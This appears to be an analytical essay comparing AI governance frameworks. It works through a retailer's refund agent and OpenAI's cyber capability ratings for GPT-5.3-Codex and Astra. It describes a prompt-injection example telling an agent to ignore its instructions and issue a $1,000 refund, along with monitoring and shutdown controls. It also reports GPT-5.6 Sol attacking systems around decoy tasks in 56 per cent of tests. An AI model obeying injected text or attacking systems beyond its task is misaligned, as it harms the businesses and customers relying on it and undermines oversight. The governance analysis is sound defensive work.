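Governments rarely sell AI models, but most want a domestic industry that does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from 3 in 2018. It put US government spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into US AI in 2025 alone, which gives the government another reason not to drive them away.

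Given these interests, one would expect light duties for companies and exemptions for the state, and both exist. Singapore's framework is voluntary, and IMDA's job includes promoting the industry that the framework addresses. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out some of the most dangerous government uses of AI. This exemption serves governments' own interests, but it also has a legal basis, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

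An election can also change a government's interests. According to Stanford HAI, the new US administration rescinded earlier AI directives in January 2025, and in February it declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that 60 countries had signed. In December, the president issued an order to curb state AI laws in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, and presented this as a way to protect free speech. Only a few passages in the framework are obvious candidates. One recommends that organisations give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in identifying and managing AI risks. Another recommends assessing the environmental impact of training and running models, which may or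 may not count as a reference to climate change. Misinformation appears mainly in the 2024 companion document on generative AI, which lists "information integrity" as one of twelve risks.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework since. The January 2023 text, including the passage on diversity, still seems to be current, so an organisation that built its procedures on it has had nothing to change. NIST changed its less formal documents sooner. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that it had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute, and had asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An organisation that depends on NIST for practical help should probably follow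 these documents as closely as the framework itself.

### Standards bodies and their income

The people who write standards often work for companies that will have to follow them, and companies and consultancies supply more than half the members of JTC 21. Such members would probably prefer rules about procedures to limits on products. ISO/IEC 42001 fits that expectation, since it lets an organisation choose its own AI objectives and criteria for acceptable risk. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave out any it considers unnecessary if it records why.

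Commercial pressure is not the only explanation. ISO uses the same structure for its standards on quality and information security, and a text for both hospitals and game studios could hardly set one limit for all of them. The result still suits companies that don't want outsiders telling them which products to abandon.

ISO also earns money from its standards. It sells ISO/IEC 42001 for roughly 200 Swiss francs and publishes separate standards on related subjects, including impact assessment and the requirements for auditors. ISO doesn't issue certificates, but some of its members have businesses that do, including BSI, the British member, which sells audits against the standard. Those members have a reason to favor requirements that an auditor can check from documents, and ISO/IEC 42001 has many. These requirements also benefit the public, because a requirement that nobody can check is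 of little use to a customer.

Standards bodies' interest in selling standards shows more clearly in disputes over access than in the text of the standards. Two campaign groups asked the European Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, and the Commission refused. CEN and fourteen national standards bodies intervened in court on the Commission's side. The EU's Court of Justice ruled for the campaigners in March 2024, holding that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them.

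### Evidence from earlier self-regulation

Older industries have better data than AI on whether voluntary rules change conduct. The US chemical industry's trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes of environmental and safety practice, but in its early years the programme had no compulsory outside checks or explicit penalties.

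In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They followed about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Firms with worse pollution and better-known names were more likely to join the program. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members.

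Because firms chose whether to join, the comparison cannot fully separate the programme's effect from the kind of firm it attracted. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and found that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by about 16 per cent relative to comparable plants. Neither study tested the programme after the association introduced compulsory outside certification in the mid-2000s, so they are evidence against promises without checks but not against self-regulation in general.

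Studies of AI companies mostly measure what the companies disclose, because AI has nothing like the public register of emissions that researchers on chemicals could use. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments that the White House first announced in July 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On the commitment to protect model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

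A zero means that a company published nothing that earned points. The company may still have guarded its weights, since there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores are more useful as a measure of whether outsiders can check a promise, and for weight security they usually could not. The gap between OpenAI's score and the average also makes it hard to treat "the labs" as one author with a shared record.

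### Industry witnesses in Congress

Companies can also influence the frameworks that governments write. Stanford HAI counted 102 AI-related witnesses at US congressional hearings in 2025, compared with 5 in 2017. It reported that industry's share had risen from 13 to 37 per cent, making industry the largest group, while the academic share had fallen to 15 per cent. The 2025 shares amount to about 38 witnesses from industry and 15 from universities. The 13 per cent figure probably comes from a year other than 2017 or a different base, because one witness out of five would be 20 per cent.

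The count shows that companies now have more opportunities than any other group to describe the problem to legislators in public. It doesn't show that legislators took their advice. Committees choose the witnesses and sometimes invite executives to criticise them. The count also doesn't distinguish between the things that companies ask for. Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, but two years later told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. The count also leaves out private meetings and written proposals, which may matter more to the wording of a law.

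### What only developers know

Developers accused of self-interest can make a strong argument that only they have some of the necessary knowledge. When OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities, it uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, along with the best tools available, to estimate what a skilled attacker could obtain. An outsider testing the public product would mostly get refusals. OpenAI also learned from experience that its earlier method of repeating the capability tests after adding safeguards was "flawed", and replaced it with separate checks on how well each safeguard works. A committee without access to the models would probably have taken longer to find the mistake.

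Developers can also point out that governments and standards bodies have interests of their own. A ministry may want investment, and a standards body may want sales. Replacing OpenAI's chief executive with a public official would swap one set of interests behind a framework for another, though the official would at least answer to voters or a court.

Developers' knowledge of their models is a convincing reason to rely on their judgment of how dangerous a model is and how well a safeguard works. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much danger other people should accept, because they have no special expertise on that question and a financial interest in allowing more risk. When OpenAI's chief executive accepts a "residual risk", he accepts it partly on behalf of people who have never used the product. Governments can obtain developers' knowledge without giving up that decision.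 IMDA, for example, drew on companies' experience but kept control of the wording. However, companies may be less willing to share the results of a bioweapons test than lessons about office software.

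## What the frameworks tell a company that deploys an AI agent

Most companies that use AI have problems closer to those of an online retailer that wants an agent to handle complaints than to those of a developer testing a model for bioweapons knowledge. Suppose the retailer builds its agent on another company's model, and the agent reads customers' order histories, answers messages about late or broken goods, and issues refunds. The retailer has to decide whether the task suits an agent, what the agent may access, when a person must approve its actions, what to record, who can stop the agent, and what a wronged customer can do.

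### The guidance available

The labs' frontier safety frameworks are little help here, but OpenAI and Anthropic give advice on agents in other documents. In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, proposed seven practices:

- Check that the agent suits the task.
- Limit its actions and require approval for the important ones.
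- Give it cautious default behaviour.
- Make its activity legible to people.
- Monitor it automatically.
- Make it traceable to someone who is accountable.
- Keep the ability to switch it off.

"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes its practices as an initial set and follows each one with open questions. When it was published, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks, and the paper's open questions are now more useful than its recommendations.

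OpenAI's later advice is more practical. *A practical guide to building agents* (spring 2025) is for product and engineering teams building their first agent. OpenAI's *Agents* page also lists a February 2026 technical guide on governed agents. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) sets out five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what people want, privacy and security. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains how Anthropic applies them to its own products.

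NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions. An organisation assigns responsibility and sets policy under Govern, describes the system and the people it could affect under Map, tests and tracks the risks under Measure, and acts on them under Manage. The functions are divided into 72 short outcomes, and the companion document on generative AI adds more than 200 suggested actions. NIST does not appear to have published a finished framework for agents, so for now a company that deploys an agent has to adapt general guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public in January 2026 how to secure agents, and NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February.

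Singapore's IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that, like the retailer, deploy AI agents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the retailer's whole system for managing AI, with clauses on leadership, planning, operation and review, and controls in an annex.

### Is a refund a suitable task?

OpenAI gives the most direct answer. It lists refund approval among the decisions that suit an agent, because approvals involve judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. It also says that ordinary software may be enough for a task that does not meet its criteria, even though it earns money when companies build agents. Some of the retailer's refunds probably don't meet those criteria. If the courier's records show that a parcel never arrived, a simple rule can approve the refund. The agent is more useful for reading a long complaint about a faulty kettle and working out which policy applies.

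Small failure rates add up over a sequence of steps, as Shavit and colleagues warned. Suppose the agent has to find the order, choose the right policy, judge the complaint, calculate the amount and issue the refund. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 90 per cent of the time. The white paper advised testing each subtask separately and then the whole agent in conditions close to real use, with priority for high-risk actions such as financial transactions. It left open how much testing is sufficient.

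IMDA provides a longer checklist. Some factors affect how much harm an error would do, such as access to personal data and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. Others affect how likely an error is, such as the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. The refund agent is risky on several of these factors because it handles money and personal data, reads messages from strangers, and issues refunds that are hard to recover once spent. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors and leaves the retailer to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

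In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells business automation, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handled about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, subject to regular audits. Another 30 per cent needed an engineer's approval, and the agent did not handle the remaining 10 per cent. A retailer could sort refunds in a similar way. But Dayos does not report how often its agent was wrong, and it built the platform itself, so the case is better evidence that the method is workable than that it is safe.

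NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for a decision that somebody can examine later, though neither covers refunds specifically. Under NIST's framework, the retailer documents the agent's purpose and limits, then formally decides whether to go ahead. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an assessment of the system's possible consequences for individuals, groups and society. Without that requirement, a retailer worried mainly about fraud might not write down what happens to a customer when the agent wrongly refuses a refund.

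### What may the agent access?

A customer's complaint can include text meant to trick the agent, which is known as prompt injection. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. It recommends several layers of defence, including classifiers that flag unsafe messages, fixed rules that block known bad inputs, and a rating of low, medium or high risk for each tool the agent can use. The 2023 white paper explicitly left out how to protect agents from hijacking, so a retailer that relied on it alone would miss one of the main risks.

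Anthropic acknowledges that its defences against prompt injection are not a guarantee. It encourages customers to think carefully about which tools, data and permissions they give an agent, and where they let it run. Anthropic can't know how the retailer's order database works, so it is reasonable to leave these choices to the retailer, but the advice to "think carefully" gives the retailer little guidance on how to make them.

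IMDA gives the most usable advice. It says an agent should have only the tools and data its task requires. The agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and an employee should not be able to grant it more access than they have themselves. IMDA also prefers controls in the surrounding software to instructions in a prompt. For the retailer, this could mean that the order system releases only the logged-in customer's records, the refund tool pays only to the original card, and the agent has no tool for changing prices or delivery addresses. If someone tricked the agent into asking for another customer's order history, the system would refuse the request.

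The retailer could test these boundaries with a method from another of IMDA's case studies. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited by logging in to seven accounts with different access rights. Knovel asked the agent indirect questions over several turns of conversation about data that the account was not permitted to access, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The retailer could create two fictional customers and try to obtain one customer's orders from the other's account.

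The retailer should also withhold data that the agent doesn't need. When Google and Singapore's government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it received.

NIST lists privacy and information security among the risks in its generative AI document and asks organisations to evaluate and document both. The document does not specify which order records a customer service agent should see. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on the quality and origin of data, but companies usually manage access rights under ISO/IEC 27001, a separate information security standard.

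### When must a person approve?

Shavit and colleagues thought some decisions, such as a large, irreversible financial transaction, were too important to delegate if there was even a small chance of error. Anthropic wants people to keep control "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made", and gives the example of an agent that finds wasteful software subscriptions but waits for approval before cancelling them. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI's practical guide recommends that agents pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person. None of the three gives an amount above which a transaction or refund counts as large.

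IMDA is less consistent. It lists "making payments" among the irreversible actions that should require approval, which would cover every refund. But its earlier description of levels of human involvement mentions approval only for payments above a predefined amount. The retailer could cite the same document to justify reviewing all refunds or only the large ones.

It is also somewhat unclear who should approve an agent's actions. The labs often give this power to the "user". Shavit and colleagues define the user as whoever starts the agent and gives it a goal, which in their example of a scheduling app is the app maker's customer. For the retailer, that would be the customer asking for a refund, who would presumably approve every one. The white paper's suggested default is that users would prefer an agent not to spend their money, but this doesn't work either, because the money belongs to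 the retailer. The retailer has to read "user" as one of its own employees. IMDA separates customers who interact with a company's agent from staff who use agents in their work, which avoids most of this problem.

No framework supplies a refund limit, so the retailer has to choose one. The $1,000 in OpenAI's guide is part of an imaginary attack. Anthropic mentions flagging anything over $100, but only as an example of what a company might tell an agent that files expenses.

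A company can decide which refunds need human review by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Suppose a review takes $4 of staff time, 5 per cent of the agent's refunds are mistaken, and reviewers catch every mistake. Checking a $50 refund would save $2.50 on average, which is less than the review costs, while checking a $200 refund would save $10. Reviews break even at $80 ($4 divided by 0.05). A cautious retailer might set a lower limit, letting the agent issue refunds of up to $50 and sending larger ones to a person.

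A limit on each refund does not limit the total. Someone who found a phrase that always worked could collect $50 a thousand times, for a total of $50,000. The retailer could add a daily ceiling of $2,000, after which every refund needs approval. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies that sells data privacy systems, does something similar for its payroll. Its human resources director sets a maximum for the total bank transfer before each monthly run, and the hardware blocks anything outside the limits.

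Neither limit protects a customer whom the agent wrongly turns down, because a refusal costs the retailer nothing and never reaches the threshold. The guidance on approval mostly covers harmful actions by an agent, and includes much less about help that it wrongly withholds. The retailer could send every disputed refusal to a person, whatever the amount.

A human check is useful only if the person does more than click "approve". IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. If no reviewer is available, the system should deny the action by default. Anthropic has found that people sometimes tune out repeated requests, and its coding product now lets users approve a whole plan at once. That suits a long programming task better than a refund, which has only one step that matters. NIST expects organisations to define,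 assess and document human oversight, and the guidance for ISO/IEC 42001's controls mentions reviewers with authority to override the system. Both let the retailer decide which refunds those reviewers see.

### What should the retailer record?

One control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use. The retailer still has to decide what to log and how long to keep it. NIST asks for monitoring in production and a documented process for tracking errors, but doesn't specify what to log either.

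IMDA advises companies to decide first what the log is for, and to give priority to high-risk activities, including financial transactions. A retailer that wants to investigate wrong refunds would record the order, the policy version the agent applied, the amount, each tool call, and the name of any employee who approved the payment. IMDA also recommends automatic alerts, for example when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too many times in a short period.

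The agent can also write out its reasoning. Shavit and colleagues thought this would help people spot errors, but noted early evidence that models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down. IMDA repeats the warning, citing later research by Anthropic. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because the return period had expired, the retailer should still check the dates. Anthropic describes how its coding agent shows people a live list of planned steps, but doesn't specify what a company should log when it builds an agent for its own customers.

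More complete logs create a privacy problem. IMDA wants companies to make it impossible to delete records of failures, while a customer in the EU may be able to demand the erasure of personal data. Shavit and colleagues also warned that stored sessions could threaten users' privacy. The retailer could reduce the conflict by logging order numbers and policy codes in the permanent record and keeping the customer's own words separately for a shorter time. It would need legal advice on how long to keep each, because none of these texts specifies a period.

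### Who can stop the agent?

NIST gives the strongest guidance on stopping an AI system. One outcome in the Manage function of its AI Risk Management Framework is that the organisation has working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and has assigned responsibility for using them. NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests setting the criteria for deactivation in advance, but the company has to choose them. A retailer whose agent issues refunds might suspend them after the agent refunds the same order twice, or after the daily total reaches three times its usual level.

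Shavit and colleagues distinguished between stopping one type of action and shutting the agent down, so the retailer could withdraw the refund tool while the agent kept answering questions about deliveries. They also recommended a fallback for interrupted work, because an agent might stop after telling a customer that a refund was on its way but before sending it. The agent should not be able to block a shutdown, and stopping it should also stop any other agents it has started.

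IMDA recommends matching the response to the seriousness of the alert. Staff can review a minor problem at a scheduled time, but a serious one may require halting the agent until someone has examined it. Anthropic says people can stop its coding agent at any time, but that feature is part of Anthropic's own product, so the retailer would have to build an equivalent for the refund agent. ISO/IEC 42001 covers responsibilities and monitoring but has no control specifically on shutdown.

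A stop button is of little use to a company that can't work without the agent. Shavit and colleagues gave the example of loan-approval chatbots that normally fail 1 per cent of the time. The company keeps only a few employees to handle those failures, so loan approvals stop when all the chatbots fail at once. A retailer that cuts its complaints staff after successfully launching an agent could be in the same position, and its managers would have a strong reason to leave a faulty agent running.

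### What can a wronged customer do?

All the frameworks are weak on redress for the deploying company's customers. Shavit and colleagues proposed that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, but they presented this as a principle for allocating responsibility and did not describe a complaints process. Anthropic's five principles include nothing on redress for its business customers' own customers. According to DevContentOps' *From AI Chatbots to AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI's practical guide says that an agent should transfer control to a person after repeated misunderstandings. That would help some customers, but not those whose complaints the agent understands and still rejects unfairly.

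IMDA advises companies to tell customers at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent, explain what the agent can decide, and provide a human contact for anyone dissatisfied with a decision. It doesn't set a deadline for a reply or suggest that the contact be able to reverse the decision. It also says companies can assign responsibilities to users, such as double-checking everything the agent says. This is reasonable for an employee with access to the records, but a customer often has no means of checking.

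NIST's framework calls for a process that lets users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. A control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a way for people to report adverse impacts. An appeal is more useful to a customer than a report because it implies that somebody will reconsider the decision. However, NIST doesn't specify who should hear the appeal or what they should be able to grant. The retailer could promise that an employee with access to the log and the authority to pay will answer every appeal within two working days.

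If the retailer doesn't resolve a customer's complaint, the customer would have to rely on the law. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's website chatbot gave wrong information about claiming a bereavement discount. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said.

### The answers compared

The last column contains example decisions for this retailer. They are its own choices, including the refund limit, and no framework supplies the figures.

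| Question | OpenAI and Anthropic | NIST | IMDA | ISO/IEC 42001 | Retailer's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task suitable? | OpenAI lists refund approval as suitable | Document the purpose and decide whether to proceed | Weigh the likelihood and impact of errors | Assess risks and effects on people | Agent handles complaints that need judgement; simple rules handle lost parcels |
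| What may it access? | Restrict tools and permissions | Evaluate privacy and security | Only what the task requires | Data controls, but no detailed access rules | Logged-in customer's orders; refunds to the original card |
| When must a person approve? | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Define and document oversight | At significant checkpoints, with payments as an example | Guidance mentions reviewers who can override | **Above $50, or after $2,000 in one day**; all disputed refusals |
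| What is recorded? | Actions and reasoning | Performance and errors | Priority for high-risk activities | Event logs at least during use | Order, policy version, amount, tool use, approver |
| Who can stop it? | The user or the deployer | People with assigned responsibility | A supervisor, depending on the alert | No specific shutdown control | Any duty manager can suspend refunds |
| What can a wronged customer do? | No complaints process | Report problems and appeal | Contact a person | Report adverse impacts | Appeal to an employee within two working days |

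### GovTech's comparison

*Comparison to other frameworks*, published by Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), could save the retailer some reading. It compares GovTech's own Agentic Risk & Capability Framework (ARC) with six others, including NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and Google's security framework, SAIF 2.0. ARC starts from what an agent can do, such as use the internet or run code, and links each capability to risks and controls.

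GovTech rates ARC "medium–high" for the detail of its instructions and "strong" for its coverage of agents. It rates NIST "low" for detail and finds that NIST addresses autonomy only in general terms. Both judgements match the retailer's experience above. GovTech rates SAIF 2.0 "medium" for detail and "strong" on agents. SAIF 2.0's principles call for a human controller, limited powers, and plans and actions that people can observe. These principles, written for security leaders, overlap with much of the retailer's list but don't give step-by-step instructions.

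GovTech rated its own framework, ARC, against its rivals' on criteria it chose, so the retailer should give little weight to ARC's good ratings. GovTech admits that ARC has no formal evaluation or data from deployed systems behind it, which is also true of most of the other frameworks. Some details also need checking. For example, GovTech lists "AIMS scope" among the documents that the EU AI Act produces, but AIMS stands for AI management system, the central term of ISO/IEC 42001, and the Act doesn't require anything by that name. The comparison leaves out ISO/IEC 42001, IMDA's framework, and the agent guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the retailer can't use it to choose among most of the texts it is considering.

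GovTech's advice on combining frameworks is more useful than its ratings. It suggests using NIST's functions for the overall process, ARC's controls for particular capabilities, and a catalogue of threats from OWASP, a software security organisation, for security testing.

### Combining the frameworks

The retailer could use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's framework to decide who is responsible. The head of customer service might own the agent, decide how much loss is tolerable and assess the effects on customers, with a quarterly review by senior managers. ISO/IEC 42001 is the better choice if business partners want a certificate, while NIST's framework is free and easier to adopt in part. Some US states also give legal advantages to companies that follow one or the other. Neither would make the agent safe without more specific controls. An auditor could certify the retailer's management system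 even if the refund limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's prompt.

IMDA recommends most of those controls. The engineers would build the limits into the refund system, give the agent its own identity, and test whether it follows policy and uses the right tools in the right order. They would run each test several times because an agent may respond differently to the same complaint.

The model's supplier knows things that the retailer cannot find out by itself. IMDA recommends asking suppliers about capabilities, data handling and security features. For the refund agent, the retailer might ask:

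- How did the supplier test the model against prompt injection, and how often did the attacks work?
- Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model?
- Does it store customers' messages, and for how long?
- Can the retailer restrict each access key to one agent and log every use of a tool?

The answers will be hard to compare. Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standard way to measure how well agents resist prompt injection, and that companies use their own methods, which nobody independently verifies. A small retailer may also have no power to negotiate. In that case, IMDA advises looking for another product or giving the agent less to do, for example by withholding sensitive data. The second option is probably more realistic, and the retailer could start with an agent that drafts refunds for employees to send.

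When the model changes, the supplier announces the update, the engineers repeat their tests, and the owner decides whether to keep the same refund limit. IMDA recommends a fuller review for a change of model than for a small edit to a prompt.

### Where the advice conflicts

OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible out of a single agent before adding more, because several agents are harder to manage. IMDA, in its case study on the open-source agent OpenClaw, warns against one "all-powerful" agent and prefers several with narrow roles. But it also lists risks of using several agents, including one the retailer could face, where a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks them above a certain amount. OpenAI is mostly concerned with performance and maintenance, and IMDA with limiting damage. For a single task like refunds, one agent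 with very few tools satisfies both. If the retailer later wants an agent to manage stock too, that should probably be a separate agent.

The texts also differ on where to put a rule. In Anthropic's expense example, the company tells the agent to flag large amounts, and OpenAI devotes much of its guide to writing clear instructions. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt. Neither lab claims that instructions are enough, and OpenAI says guardrails also need strict access controls. The retailer can put the $50 limit in both the prompt and the refund system. The prompt lets the agent explain the limit to the customer, and the refund system enforces it if the agent gets it wrong.

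A gradual launch would resolve the conflict over whether a person should approve every payment or only large ones. IMDA recommends rolling agents out in stages, so the retailer could begin by having an employee approve every refund. If reviewers found no mistakes in the first 500, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.6 per cent, by the common statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. The retailer could then let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. The estimate assumes that the reviewers were paying attention and that later claims resemble the first 500. The second assumption may fail once people learn that the agent pays small claims without approval, so the retailer would need to keep reviewing a sample of them.

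## What the frameworks tell a company that builds frontier models

Before the retailer can build its agent, the company that developed the underlying model has to decide whether the model is safe enough to sell. Planning is harder for the developer than for the retailer, because the developer needs rules for abilities its models may not have yet.

### The threshold rule

Most frontier safety frameworks link capability thresholds to safeguards by an if-then rule. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, applying it takes five steps:

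1. Choose a risk. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, out of reach with older tools (such as those of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.
2. Set a threshold. OpenAI has two for each capability. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical model could create a new kind of danger with no precedent.
3. Test the model. Automated tests come first, each with a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower work, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies.
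4. Apply the matching safeguards. A High model needs them before release, along with tighter security during development. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
5. Decide whether to release it. The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the chief executive or a designate decides.

The main advantage of the rule is that a company can work out what it would have to do about a dangerous ability before it has a model with that ability, when caution does not yet delay a product. But somebody still has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and the cyber thresholds show how difficult that can be.

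OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many" hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI attaches no numbers to "reasonably hardened" or "many", so a test score alone can't determine whether a model meets either definition. The company had to apply both definitions within seven months of 2026.

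### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

On 5 February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a first for the company. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It used one test for each skill:

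- On professional "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, the new model matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent.
- On simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

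GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the threshold on all three tests. OpenAI considered this "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model qualified as High but couldn't rule this out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

Version 2 of the framework allowed this caution without clearly requiring it. The Safety Advisory Group must weigh all the evidence, and a less careful company could have concluded from the same results that the model fell short of the definition. Some outside evidence suggested the same. The security lab Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of its attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests planning across several stages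 of an attack. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described High as a "conservative deployment posture". Sam Altman, less precisely, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported. The difference between a precautionary rating and a demonstrated capability had no effect on the safeguards, but it matters to anyone who reads the ratings as a record of what models can do.

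Once OpenAI had chosen the rating, the framework required High-standard security and protection against misuse before release. It left the choice of protections to the company, since the appendix offers only examples, with a warning that they are not a definitive checklist. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and recorded strikes against each account. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber capabilities by default, and only those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity. The Safety Advisory Group found these protections sufficient, though the same framework would also have allowed a developer to verify all users before giving them access.

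The duty to guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use is also ambiguous, because OpenAI says the danger arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A developer that adopted this text would have to decide whether the duty covers a model that is skilled at hacking but can't work alone for long.

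### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's next decision was about Astra, which was still in development. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If Astra was Critical, the rule required OpenAI to halt further development until a Critical standard existed.

OpenAI tightened its controls, then paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The tightened controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of workloads were still on hold, while some training and evaluation continued. It attributed its two-week training pause mainly to the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve Astra.

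Under the framework, OpenAI could argue that the duty to halt began only when it established that a model was Critical, and that by then it had the new controls. A stricter reader could reply that "halt further development" means halting all development, and that OpenAI should have published the Critical standard before resuming any. The first reading fits the text at least as well, because the framework requires additional safeguards, not a halt, for models "forecasted" to reach Critical. But the text has no clear rule for a model that might already be Critical, and OpenAI was in that situation for more than three weeks. A developer writing its own framework could add a sentence specifying whether the full duty applies when it is unsure if a model is Critical.

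The company should also budget for the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring raises the computing cost of the model use it covers by roughly 20 per cent.

OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

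This is strong evidence of skill, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI may have relied on unpublished results, or it may have chosen the higher rating because it was unsure, as it did in February.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The framework permitted this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI cited several test results as evidence. In one test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted decoy targets near very difficult hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

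The framework requires OpenAI to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. The announcement gives the 91.5 per cent result but not the required level, so readers cannot tell by how much Astra exceeded it. Refusals are only one safeguard, backed by classifiers and account monitoring.

OpenAI also decided that a Critical model needed restricted access from the first day. The framework lists limits on who can use a model as a possible safeguard, but does not require them at either level. The standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers received the advanced capabilities first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

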